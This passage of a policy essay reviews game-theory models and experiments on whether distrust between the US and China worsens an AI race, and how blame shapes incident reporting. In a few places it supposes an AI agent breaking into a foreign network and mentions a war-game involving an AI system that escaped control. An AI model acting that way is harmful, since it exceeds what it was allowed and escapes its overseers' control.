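*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, presents a model that can produce either game, despite its title. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance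 of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

A country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected reward if it accelerates while its rival does not. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared cost c, and has the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so a shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 produces a trust dilemma.

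The trust threshold also follows from their payoffs and equals the gain divided by the cost, c. It is 53% when c is 3 and 10% when c is 16. When the gain is larger than c, the threshold is above 100%, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

The main weakness of this model, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, is that it assumes both countries see the same risks and rewards. Suppose instead that Washington puts the shared cost at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing would accelerate no matter what it expected Washington to do, and Washington would be right to distrust it. More contact between the two would help only if it changed Beijing's view of the danger.

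In another version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation can then survive even when the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared loss, as long as steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any round. A government that thinks AGI is close expects fewer of these benefits, so it has less reason to cooperate.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by another RAND author (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that the United States and China sabotage each other. Trust could make no difference in a game like that until someone changed the payoffs.

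### Why trust may matter only at middling levels of danger

In the RAND model, once one country accelerates, the other adds no danger by joining in, so it never benefits from holding back alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. The answer depends mainly on how bad losing control would be relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. The state's head start, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about the technology also affect the result.

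In one model, two evenly matched states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with little technical uncertainty. If the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race whatever they expect of each other. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each state pauses even if the other races, because it would rather lose the race than add to the danger. Between these thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. With twice the technical uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that doubts racing would succeed has less reason to race.

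Trust can also make no difference when one state is well ahead. The leader may prefer to pause while the state behind prefers to race, since the state behind could catch up during the leader's pause. The leader could understand its rival's intentions perfectly and still be unable to get a mutual pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, citing warnings from scientists, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and much of it is American or British, so it is a poor guide to opinion in Beijing. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, they concede that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do more good than harm. They add that even if this changed, problems of trust and verification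 might prevent a pause.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find a similar pattern with a different model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. When it is high, the only such equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader slows down to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are possible. The model is about firms, but they think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

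In both models, trust changes the outcome only when governments think the danger is moderate. They race even if they trust each other when they think the danger is small, and hold back even without trust when they think it is overwhelming.

### How much trust is enough?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

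In one model, two firms develop a technology that could at any moment cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Either firm can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. In the version about trust, the technology is dangerous enough that each firm would stop if it knew the other would. But each firm thinks its rival may be irrational, in which case the rival would never stop. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, which is narrower than trust between societies but has the same effect on the decision.

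If trust is low, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even if both firms are in fact rational. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, stopping first is worth the risk, and the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks as trust rises further. This result is the clearest formal support for the claim that distrust alone can lead to disaster when both parties want safety.

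The trust required can be small. With illustrative parameter values and a moderate delay in the news, the middle zone starts when each firm thinks there is about a 9% chance that the other is rational, and the high zone starts at about 17%. These figures are low because the example is extreme, with stopping together worth more than eight times as much as racing on. With a less dangerous technology, the firms would need more trust.

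The model also assumes that the risk disappears when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the risk remained, higher background risk could prolong the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect. A government might race for the same reason if it believed catastrophe was likely whatever it did.

### When more information makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented an early and influential model suggesting that rivals who fear each other can increase the danger by learning more about each other. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the result, teams that know too much about a rival's progress spend less on safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

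A team that knows it is slightly behind a rival might cut a few safety tests to get in front, and one that knows it is slightly ahead might do the same to stay there. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting tests would achieve anything. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are nearly level. However, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, each team in the 2016 model chooses its level of safety only once. The model therefore leaves out the main reason to expect openness to help, which is that a team could slow down after seeing another do so.

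When firms can respond to each other, they are often more likely to show restraint if they know what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

But Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that faster news can also do harm when trust is at a middle level. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day. If each can quickly learn whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to continue briefly and check first, and the plan collapses. Very fast news makes stopping possible again, because a firm can stop first and expect its rival to follow almost at once. In their example, with trust at about 8%, the speed of news needed to make stopping first worthwhile is roughly four times the speed that wrecks the joint plan.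 A modest improvement in openness could therefore leave two distrustful rivals worse off.

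## Do people cooperate less with societies they distrust?

In experiments, people who expect a partner to cooperate are much more likely to cooperate themselves. The partner's nationality matters less, and it made almost no difference when American and Chinese students played each other. Nearly all of this evidence comes from strangers playing for little or no money, so it's a better guide to how trust works than to what a government would do.

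### Expecting a partner to cooperate

The broadest evidence is *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012), a meta-analysis that statistically combines 212 results from studies dating from 1960 to 2011. All the studies used the prisoner's dilemma or similar games.

Some of the original researchers measured trust by asking players what they expected their partner to do in that game. Others used questionnaires about whether people in general are honest. Expectations about the partner had a correlation of 0.58 with cooperation, while general trust had a correlation of only 0.26. Expectations therefore account statistically for about a third of the variation in cooperation, and general trust for about 7%. This is another reason to be wary of surveys about trust in foreigners in general.

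The 0.58 is surprising, because in a prisoner's dilemma expectations should make no difference to players who care only about money. The likely explanation is that many people would rather match a cooperative partner than exploit one, which makes the game a trust dilemma for them. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse et al., 2026) found that such conditional cooperation was a route to shared solutions in every country studied. It's much less clear that a government would be reluctant to exploit a rival that trusted it, since some officials would consider that part of their job.

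Balliet and Van Lange also asked whether trust matters more when the players' interests conflict more. They measured conflict with an index:

(reward for mutual cooperation − payoff for mutual defection) ÷ (payoff for defecting alone − payoff for cooperating alone)

With payoffs of 3, 2, 4 and 1, in that order, the index is 1/3. A lower index means more conflict, because cheating is more tempting or the players gain less from mutual cooperation. The average correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.65 in studies with an index of 0.33 and 0.45 in studies with an index of 0.50. If the same holds between states, distrust should do more damage to talks on mutual limits than to an arrangement for incident warnings.

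These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A player who has decided to defect may claim she expected to be cheated so that she looks less greedy, or she may assume that others think as she does. Balliet and Van Lange reply that the correlation was about the same whether researchers asked about expectations before the choice (0.58) or after it (0.55). That is weak evidence, since a player can decide before anyone asks. Their better evidence is that when experimenters changed what players expected, cooperation changed too. Expectations do seem to affect cooperation, though the 0.58 correlation may overstate the effect.

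### Partners from other countries

The psychologists Angela Dorrough and Andreas Glöckner had 1,200 people from Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States play a prisoner's dilemma online. Players knew only their partner's nationality. According to the Max Planck Society's *Clichés about nations govern our actions*, they had strong expectations about each nationality and acted on them, but were often wrong. Many expected the Japanese to be very cooperative, but Japanese players weren't, probably because they expected little cooperation from others. Players expected little cooperation from Israelis, who were quite willing to share. Across the six countries, expected and actual cooperation were negatively correlated.

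Players' expectations explained only part of how much they gave. They also favoured their compatriots and people from poorer countries, and gave Mexicans and Indians more than they expected to get back.

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment with 18,411 people. Each participant made 12 decisions, each with a new partner and without learning what the partner had done. They started with 10 units of money and could give any number to the partner, who received double that amount. The partner was a compatriot, someone from another named country, or a person of unstated nationality. In most countries the money was imaginary, but paying people real money in Brazil, India and Poland made no detectable difference.

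People gave more to compatriots in all 42 places, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices vary). It was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. Participants mostly favoured compatriots and showed little sign of punishing foreigners, whom they treated much like partners of unknown nationality.

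Participants also expected more from compatriots, but in the statistical model these expectations account for only 0.06 of the 0.29 total effect of having a compatriot as partner, or roughly a fifth. The rest presumably reflects a preference for helping one's own. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021) compared cooperation in the United States and Britain with cooperation in Morocco and Turkey, and found that the gap came mostly from what people believed others would do. So beliefs may explain why some societies cooperate more than others, while preference explains more of why people favour their compatriots.

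Neither experiment isolates the effect of distrusting a rival. The foreign partners in the 42-nation experiment came from 16 places, including the United States and Hong Kong but not mainland China, so no American made a decision about a mainland Chinese partner.

Conflict between countries seems to make people less generous. In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, Clemens, Orifici and colleagues asked 6,182 people in autumn 2023 to divide real money between themselves and recipients from each of 25 countries. People gave less when they saw a conflict between their country and the recipient's, or when there actually was one. Distrust doesn't explain this, because the recipients had no decision to make and so couldn't cheat. In other games, some of what looks like distrust between hostile societies may therefore be unwillingness to benefit the other side, which verification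 wouldn't change.

In *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation*, Kuroda, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the pairing that matters most for AI, the United States and China. They recruited 321 students at Chapman University in California and 306 at Wuhan University in China, in December 2020 and March 2022. Each student played a single prisoner's dilemma for real money. An American student earned $8 if both players cooperated, $4 if both defected, $12 for defecting alone and $2 for cooperating alone. The payoffs in tokens were the same for Chinese students, whose tokens were converted into yuan. Afterwards the students guessed what share of players from their partner's country had cooperated.

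| Players | Partner | Share who cooperated | Average guess about partner's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| American | Chinese | 54.4% | 57.3% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 47.2% | 56.9% |
| Chinese | American | 46.9% | 53.5% |

Neither the Americans nor the Chinese students cooperated significantly less with players from the other country than with players from their own. The Americans' average opinion of China was slightly below neutral, yet they overestimated how much Chinese players would cooperate, so people can evidently dislike a country without expecting its people to cheat. The Chinese students' guess about Americans was almost exactly right.

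Individual students' expectations were still linked to how much they cooperated. Chinese students who guessed ten points higher cooperated about 12 points more, and American students about 6 points more. Within each nationality, students who thought better of the other country also cooperated more with it, but this link was not statistically significant in the combined sample.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the researchers calculated that a comparison of this kind would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 16 percentage points. Students may also be more open to foreigners than other people in their countries, and the students in the experiment had no reason to expect an anonymous student in Wuhan or California to behave like the Chinese or American government.

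### Judging a rival's proposals and moves

Distrust can also undermine cooperation earlier, when people judge what an offer is worth. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues tested this with actual peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). Israeli Jews rated a plan written by their own government less favourably when the researchers told them it was Palestinian. In a second study, both Jewish and Arab Israelis rated a Palestinian plan less favourably when they believed the other side had written it.

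The effect depended on politics as well as nationality. Arab participants and Jewish "hawks", but not Jewish "doves", thought a proposal attributed to the dovish Israeli government of the time was bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. A third study looked at whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on the supposed author, which is easy when a plan contains a phrase as open to interpretation as "security arrangements".

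It can be reasonable to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. The opponent may know of a loophole, and its enthusiasm for a clause is some evidence that the clause favours it. An American official who received a Chinese draft on AI incident reporting would be right to read it closely. But in the first Israeli study, those who rejected the plan because of its label were rejecting terms their own government had written.

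A common remedy for such misjudgements is to see things from the rival's side. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), using parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. In both publics they found signs of security dilemma thinking, the reasoning behind the spiral of arming. Asking people to take the other country's perspective helped less than many scholars had assumed, and it could backfire when people felt that their country's interests or identity were threatened. Someone who imagines how Beijing sees the world may conclude that Beijing is frightened, or that it has every reason to want America weakened. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of research on American and Chinese habits of perception, also warns that perspective-taking and empathy carry risks as remedies.

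Governments also have to justify restraint to their own publics. An experiment during the US–China trade war, summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, tested ways the Chinese government could back down without angering its public. Presenting the outcome as a win for China helped, but Washington could undo that benefit by claiming a win for America, even when America was the one backing down. Two governments that agreed to slow AI development could face the same problem if each told its citizens that it had got the better of the other.

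### Simulations of an AI race

Role-playing exercises come closer to the decisions in question. In Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and AI companies while AI advances towards systems that could transform society. In 2024, its facilitators published an account of 43 games over four years. Players often raced, and racing tended to destabilise the game. They also repeatedly negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. RAND has run exercises in which participants play the senior officials advising an American president in an AI crisis. In a scenario involving a large cyberattack, players' preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state or an AI system that had escaped control.

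The exercises are useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as nobody knowing whom to call in Beijing, but they are weak evidence about trust. The designers decide how dangerous racing is and how much the winner gains, and those two choices can determine in advance whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Players lose nothing if the simulation ends in catastrophe. When an American plays China's leader, the result mainly shows how Americans imagine China. The 43 games also can't show whether distrust caused an agreement to fail, because that would require running the same scenario many times and varying only how trustworthy the rival appeared.

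### From players to governments

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, while most players in these experiments meet only once. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the average correlation in the meta-analysis was 0.58 for both single and repeated games.

Higher stakes probably reduce cooperation. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied the British game show *Golden Balls*, whose contestants often played for very large sums. Contestants cooperated less when more money was at stake. The stakes weren't randomly assigned, so something else about those episodes could explain the result, but it is a reason not to assume that the half of students who cooperate for $8 would still cooperate if a decisive military advantage were at stake.

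Governments also decide in groups, and groups behave differently from individuals. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.60 between individuals and 0.43 between groups, though only 20 of the results involved groups. In a large experiment listed among Kertzer's work, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's determination than individuals did, and revised them less after receiving new information. If cabinets do the same, costly signals of reassurance will work more slowly than a simple application of Bayes' rule implies.

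There is some direct evidence that survey findings hold for officials. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in which people who feel their country is powerful see more threats abroad. The same pattern appears in published US government records from the Cold War, where a sense of US power goes with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. Those officials were writing privately for each other, with far more information than a survey respondent has. This makes it harder to dismiss psychological experiments as irrelevant to governments. However, the records concern perceived threat, and nobody has done a similar check for trust and cooperation.

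The experiments support the weaker version of claim 2, that trust makes coordination easier. It's reasonable to think that an official who expects Beijing or Washington to break an AI agreement will be less willing to sign it, but the size of this effect could be quite different from any measured in the laboratory.

More trust might not help. In one experiment that Balliet and Van Lange describe, researchers led some groups to believe that they resembled the group they were playing against. Those groups expected more cooperation from the other side, as individuals would have, but they tended to take advantage of it.

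## Why might distrust turn failures into blame?

The argument's third claim, that distrust turns partial failures into blame and so lets them recur, requires four things to happen in order:

1. Something goes wrong, and outsiders can't tell why.
2. A distrustful observer concludes that it was deliberate or negligent.
3. The accused side expects the same treatment next time, so it hides its next failure.
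4. Others learn nothing from the hidden failure and repeat it.

Historians and political scientists have directly studied how governments interpret a rival's conduct. The evidence that blame leads people to hide mistakes, and that others learn less as a result, comes from hospitals and from aviation within one country. Knowledge of what happens when one side retaliates for an accident comes mainly from theory and from experiments with individuals.

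### How one accident starts a feud

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two states each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose they play many rounds and both follow tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Without accidents, they always cooperate and average 4 per round. In round 2 below, state A defects by accident, perhaps because one of its AI agents breaks into a network in state B.

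| Round | State A | State B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |

Rounds 3 and 4 then repeat, and each state averages 2.5. Neither state wanted a feud, and each can truthfully say it is only responding to the other.

Only another accident can end the alternation. Both states return to cooperation if the one due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, and both start defecting if the other defects by mistake. When accidents are rare, these two ways out are equally likely, and any single accident during mutual cooperation or mutual defection restarts the alternation. In the long run, the states therefore spend half their time alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. The four outcomes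 are equally frequent, so the average payoff is (4 + 0 + 5 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.75. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players choosing at random would get the same average.

Making accidents rarer only postpones the damage. If each state errs once in 100 rounds, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average before the first accident. The long-run average is still 2.75 because, as *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) notes, the starting position eventually stops mattering if there are any errors at all.

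A more forgiving rule repairs most of this. Under generous tit-for-tat, a player sometimes cooperates even after the other defects. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) credits the rule to Molander (1985). If both states forgive a third of defections at random, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. With one error in 100 rounds, the average payoff is about 3.9.

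A state can overlook many defections, but if it overlooks too many, its rival does better by cheating. A rival that always defects gets 5 when it is forgiven and 2 when it isn't, so if the chance of forgiveness is g, it averages 2 + 3g. That exceeds the 4 it would get from cooperation once g is above two-thirds.

The state that caused the accident can also end the feud by accepting one retaliation without answering it. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that this contrite version of tit-for-tat restores cooperation faster than the generous one if the other players have also adapted to errors, but that the generous one works better if they haven't. Contrition requires a government to know that its own system was at fault and to accept a punishment it thinks undeserved, which may be hard to defend at home.

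### Why distrust makes forgiveness rarer

A government deciding whether to forgive an incident has to judge whether it was an accident. Suppose the government thinks a well-meaning rival would cause such an incident in 5% of years and a hostile one in 20%. If it was 90% confident beforehand that the rival meant well, Bayes' rule lowers this to 69% after the incident. If it was only 50% confident, the figure falls to 20%. Two governments can therefore reason soundly from the same evidence, yet the more trusting one still has good reason to treat the incident as an accident, while the other has good reason to retaliate.

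A long record would help, because a government could compare the number of incidents with the number that accidents alone would produce. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness* describes a strategy that makes this comparison. If errors occur 5% of the time, a player that has cooperated 100 times should expect about five defections from an honest partner. Six would be unremarkable, but twelve would be more than three standard deviations above the average. The tests of this strategy assume that the player knows the error rate, but nobody knows how often a carefully supervised AI agent would break into a foreign network by accident. Washington and Beijing could therefore disagree about whether three intrusions in a year were too many to be accidental.

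### An experiment with accidental defections

People are often more forgiving than tit-for-tat. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round there was a seven-in-eight chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main version, the computer reversed each player's intended move one time in eight. Players knew this and learned when it had reversed their own move, but not whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

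A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the version. When the partner gained only 3, always defecting was the best strategy, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds. With larger gains, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. The table shows the most rewarding version, played at three error rates.

| Chance that the computer reversed a move | Cooperation overall | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after retaliating |
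|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were more lenient when a defection could have been an accident. Many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. This counts against the claim that unclear causes lead to blame. But these players had been told that accidents were common, and they had no particular reason to think badly of their partner. A government that suspects its rival and doubts that the rival's accidents are real lacks both of these reasons to be lenient.

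More lenient strategies also earned more. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that, with errors one time in eight and the largest gains from cooperation, a player who defected only after two defections in a row would earn 29.7 points per game. Tit-for-tat would earn 29.0, never cooperating again after a single defection 24.0, and always defecting 21.0. Tit-for-tat did nearly as well as the more lenient rule partly because eight rounds leave little time for repeated retaliation, and partly because many partners were also lenient.

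Even so, about 23% of players in this version appear to have followed the rule of always defecting. Some almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it would have earned them more. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that such players may have believed everyone else would defect, and the errors made that belief harder to disprove. Distrust between governments can last for the same reason if they never test it. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, reports that another team later repeated the experiment successfully. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, describes a separate experiment in which errors also reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat.

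### How governments explain a rival's conduct

The best-known study of a distrustful official is Holsti's *The belief system and national images* (1962), which examined how the beliefs of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, shaped his picture of the Soviet Union. Dulles took Soviet hostility as given and treated friendlier conduct as a sign of weakness or a propaganda ploy. Political psychologists call this the inherent bad faith model. Someone who reasons this way can't learn that a rival has become less hostile, because they take threats as proof of hostility and explain away concessions. If Beijing voluntarily reported an AI accident to such an official, the official would probably conclude that the accident was worse than Beijing admitted, or that the report was for show.

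*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes a related habit in Dulles's public statements about the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death and about Soviet disarmament efforts. Dulles tended to credit good outcomes to his own side's efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond its control. If American pressure caused every Soviet concession, the obvious response to a concession was more pressure.

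Dulles's public statements may have exaggerated his suspicion, since he also had to persuade Congress and America's allies. In one private discussion of an intelligence estimate, he reportedly said that Soviet behaviour had improved, though Soviet intentions were doubtless still bad. According to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, Dulles and President Eisenhower changed their view of the Soviet Union only in 1956, three years after Stalin died. Evidence could therefore reduce even Dulles's distrust, but slowly, and an AI incident might require a decision within hours.

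Studies have found similar patterns in people other than Dulles. In 1974 the psychologists Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi asked Hindus in southern India to explain the behaviour of Hindus and Muslims in short stories. The participants tended to attribute a Hindu's good behaviour to character and bad behaviour to circumstances, and did roughly the reverse for Muslims. Thomas Pettigrew later named this the ultimate attribution error. Daniel Heradstveit, a Norwegian political scientist, found a similar tendency in interviews with Arab and Israeli elites in the 1970s. An American official who thinks this way would blame an accident at an American laboratory on how hard the technology is to control, but would blame the same accident at a Chinese laboratory on Chinese recklessness.

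The political scientist Robert Jervis thought his colleagues were too quick to call such readings irrational. The central hypothesis of *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. In a laboratory experiment that illustrates this, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colour for their suit, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. But Jervis argued that if someone has good grounds for thinking the Russians aggressive, it is logical for them to be suspicious of a Russian proposal. Churchill was no more open-minded than Chamberlain. Both fitted each Nazi action into their existing beliefs, and Churchill was right about Hitler because his beliefs were better.

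This makes it hard to tell a bias from a sound judgement at the time. An official who blames Beijing for an ambiguous AI incident may be repeating Dulles's mistake or may be right. Jervis also warned that psychology must be applied to states with great care, since a government can check one official's reading against another's. But the officials may all share the same assumption. According to the political scientist James Richter, the American and Soviet governments both believed during the Cold War that accommodation would lead the other to demand more, which hampered their negotiations. This is evidence about governments, but it concerns their general view of each other, not their response to accidents.

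### Why people hide their mistakes

Unlike players in the tit-for-tat game, governments can hide some of their defections from each other. The best evidence on whether blame makes people hide what they did wrong comes from hospitals.

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, joined a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. Investigators spent six months looking for errors and near misses through patients' charts, visits and confidential reports. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, the rate they found was higher in units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74), although Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer mistakes. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days.

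Edmondson's explanation was that the better teams reported more of their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. Comparing errors by how they were found supports her more directly. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that they also found in the charts. If good teams had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown it more clearly.

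Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that a nurse in one of the punitive units who had made an error told the researchers, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Attitudes varied between units of the same hospital, which suggests that the immediate manager mattered a lot. However, eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson could not separate the errors staff made from those investigators detected. The study also doesn't show that open units harmed fewer patients.

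Rivals can misread each other's incident records. If American developers disclose 20 AI incidents and Chinese developers disclose two, the American systems may be more dangerous, or the Chinese developers may be more afraid to report. Treating the higher number as proof of recklessness gives both sides a reason to report less. If a hidden incident later comes to light, the concealment becomes a reason for distrust.

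Research on medical errors suggests that fear of punishment is a common obstacle to reporting but not the only one. A nurse in *Nursing Errors in Iranian Nurses* said nobody would report an error if the result was punishment. *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors*, a review of many studies, found fear of consequences more often in East Asia and the Middle East than in the United States, where studies more often mentioned the working climate.

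American aviation shows how people can report mistakes when they don't have to fear the regulator. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting programme, but pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

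No manager can dismiss a government the way one can dismiss a nurse or a pilot, but a government might still hide an AI accident from a rival to avoid sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack. It might also want to keep an unfixed security flaw secret or avoid embarrassment at home, and those reasons would remain even if it trusted the rival completely. The hospital and aviation studies therefore make it plausible that states would hide accidents from each other, but they don't show how much of that concealment distrust would cause. Evidence on that has to come from accidents and outbreaks that crossed borders.

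### From a report to a lesson

Reporting a failure doesn't guarantee that others will learn about it. Nurses in *Learning from patient safety incidents* described a reporting system in which information went to management and stopped there, so colleagues had little chance to learn from it. A channel for reporting AI incidents between two governments could have the same fault. Beijing might warn Washington about a dangerous failure in an AI agent, and Washington might keep the details secret from the American companies whose agents could fail in the same way.

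People also fail to learn when they have nothing to fear. Edmondson and Anita Tucker later studied nurses in nine hospitals chosen for their efforts to improve quality. Most of the problems the nurses met, such as a missing drug or piece of equipment, were nobody's personal mistake. Yet the nurses just worked around problems 93% of the time, and told someone who might remove the cause only 7% of the time. They had too little time, and their profession admired people who coped alone. AI developers working to a release date may be in a similar position, and better relations between their governments wouldn't give them more time.

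### Does removing blame protect the negligent?

If an investigation assigns no blame, a careless developer may escape the consequences and take the same risk again. This objection is stronger between rival governments, because one that wanted to test the other's defences could call a deliberate intrusion an accident. In the repeated game, such a rival gains once the other side forgives more than two-thirds of defections.

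The usual reply is to investigate the cause separately from assigning responsibility. A no-blame investigation tries only to prevent the failure from happening again, while regulators and courts can still punish misconduct using evidence they gather themselves. American law, for example, bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages, but victims' families can still sue. The aviation reporting programme also excludes crimes and deliberate violations from its protection, so a pilot can't use it to excuse flying drunk.

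No-blame investigations work within one country because people who forgo blame there can still seek justice elsewhere. An injured country usually has no court that can compel the other country to appear, and would have to rely on that country's regulators to punish a negligent company. If it distrusts those regulators, it may see a no-blame investigation as a way of letting the company off. There is also no obvious equivalent of NASA that both Washington and Beijing would trust with confidential reports.

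Governments could make the question of fault less important by agreeing on compensation in advance. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was negligent. A similar rule for AI would let a country recover its losses without proving carelessness. The country would still have to show whose system caused the damage, which is much harder with a cyberattack than with a fallen satellite.

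## Did distrustful countries learn from past accidents and outbreaks?

Distrustful countries did learn from the Chernobyl disaster, the shooting down of Korean Air Lines flight 007 and the COVID-19 pandemic, though they learned some lessons much more easily than others. After the two Cold War disasters, governments agreed on rules for future emergencies within months, while they were still accusing each other over the disasters themselves. Evidence about causes took longer to emerge, and outside experts on COVID-19 were still waiting for some of it in 2025.

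In all three cases, governments also kept information from their own citizens and officials, so distrust between societies can't be the only reason for the secrecy and may not be the main one.

### The explosion at Chernobyl

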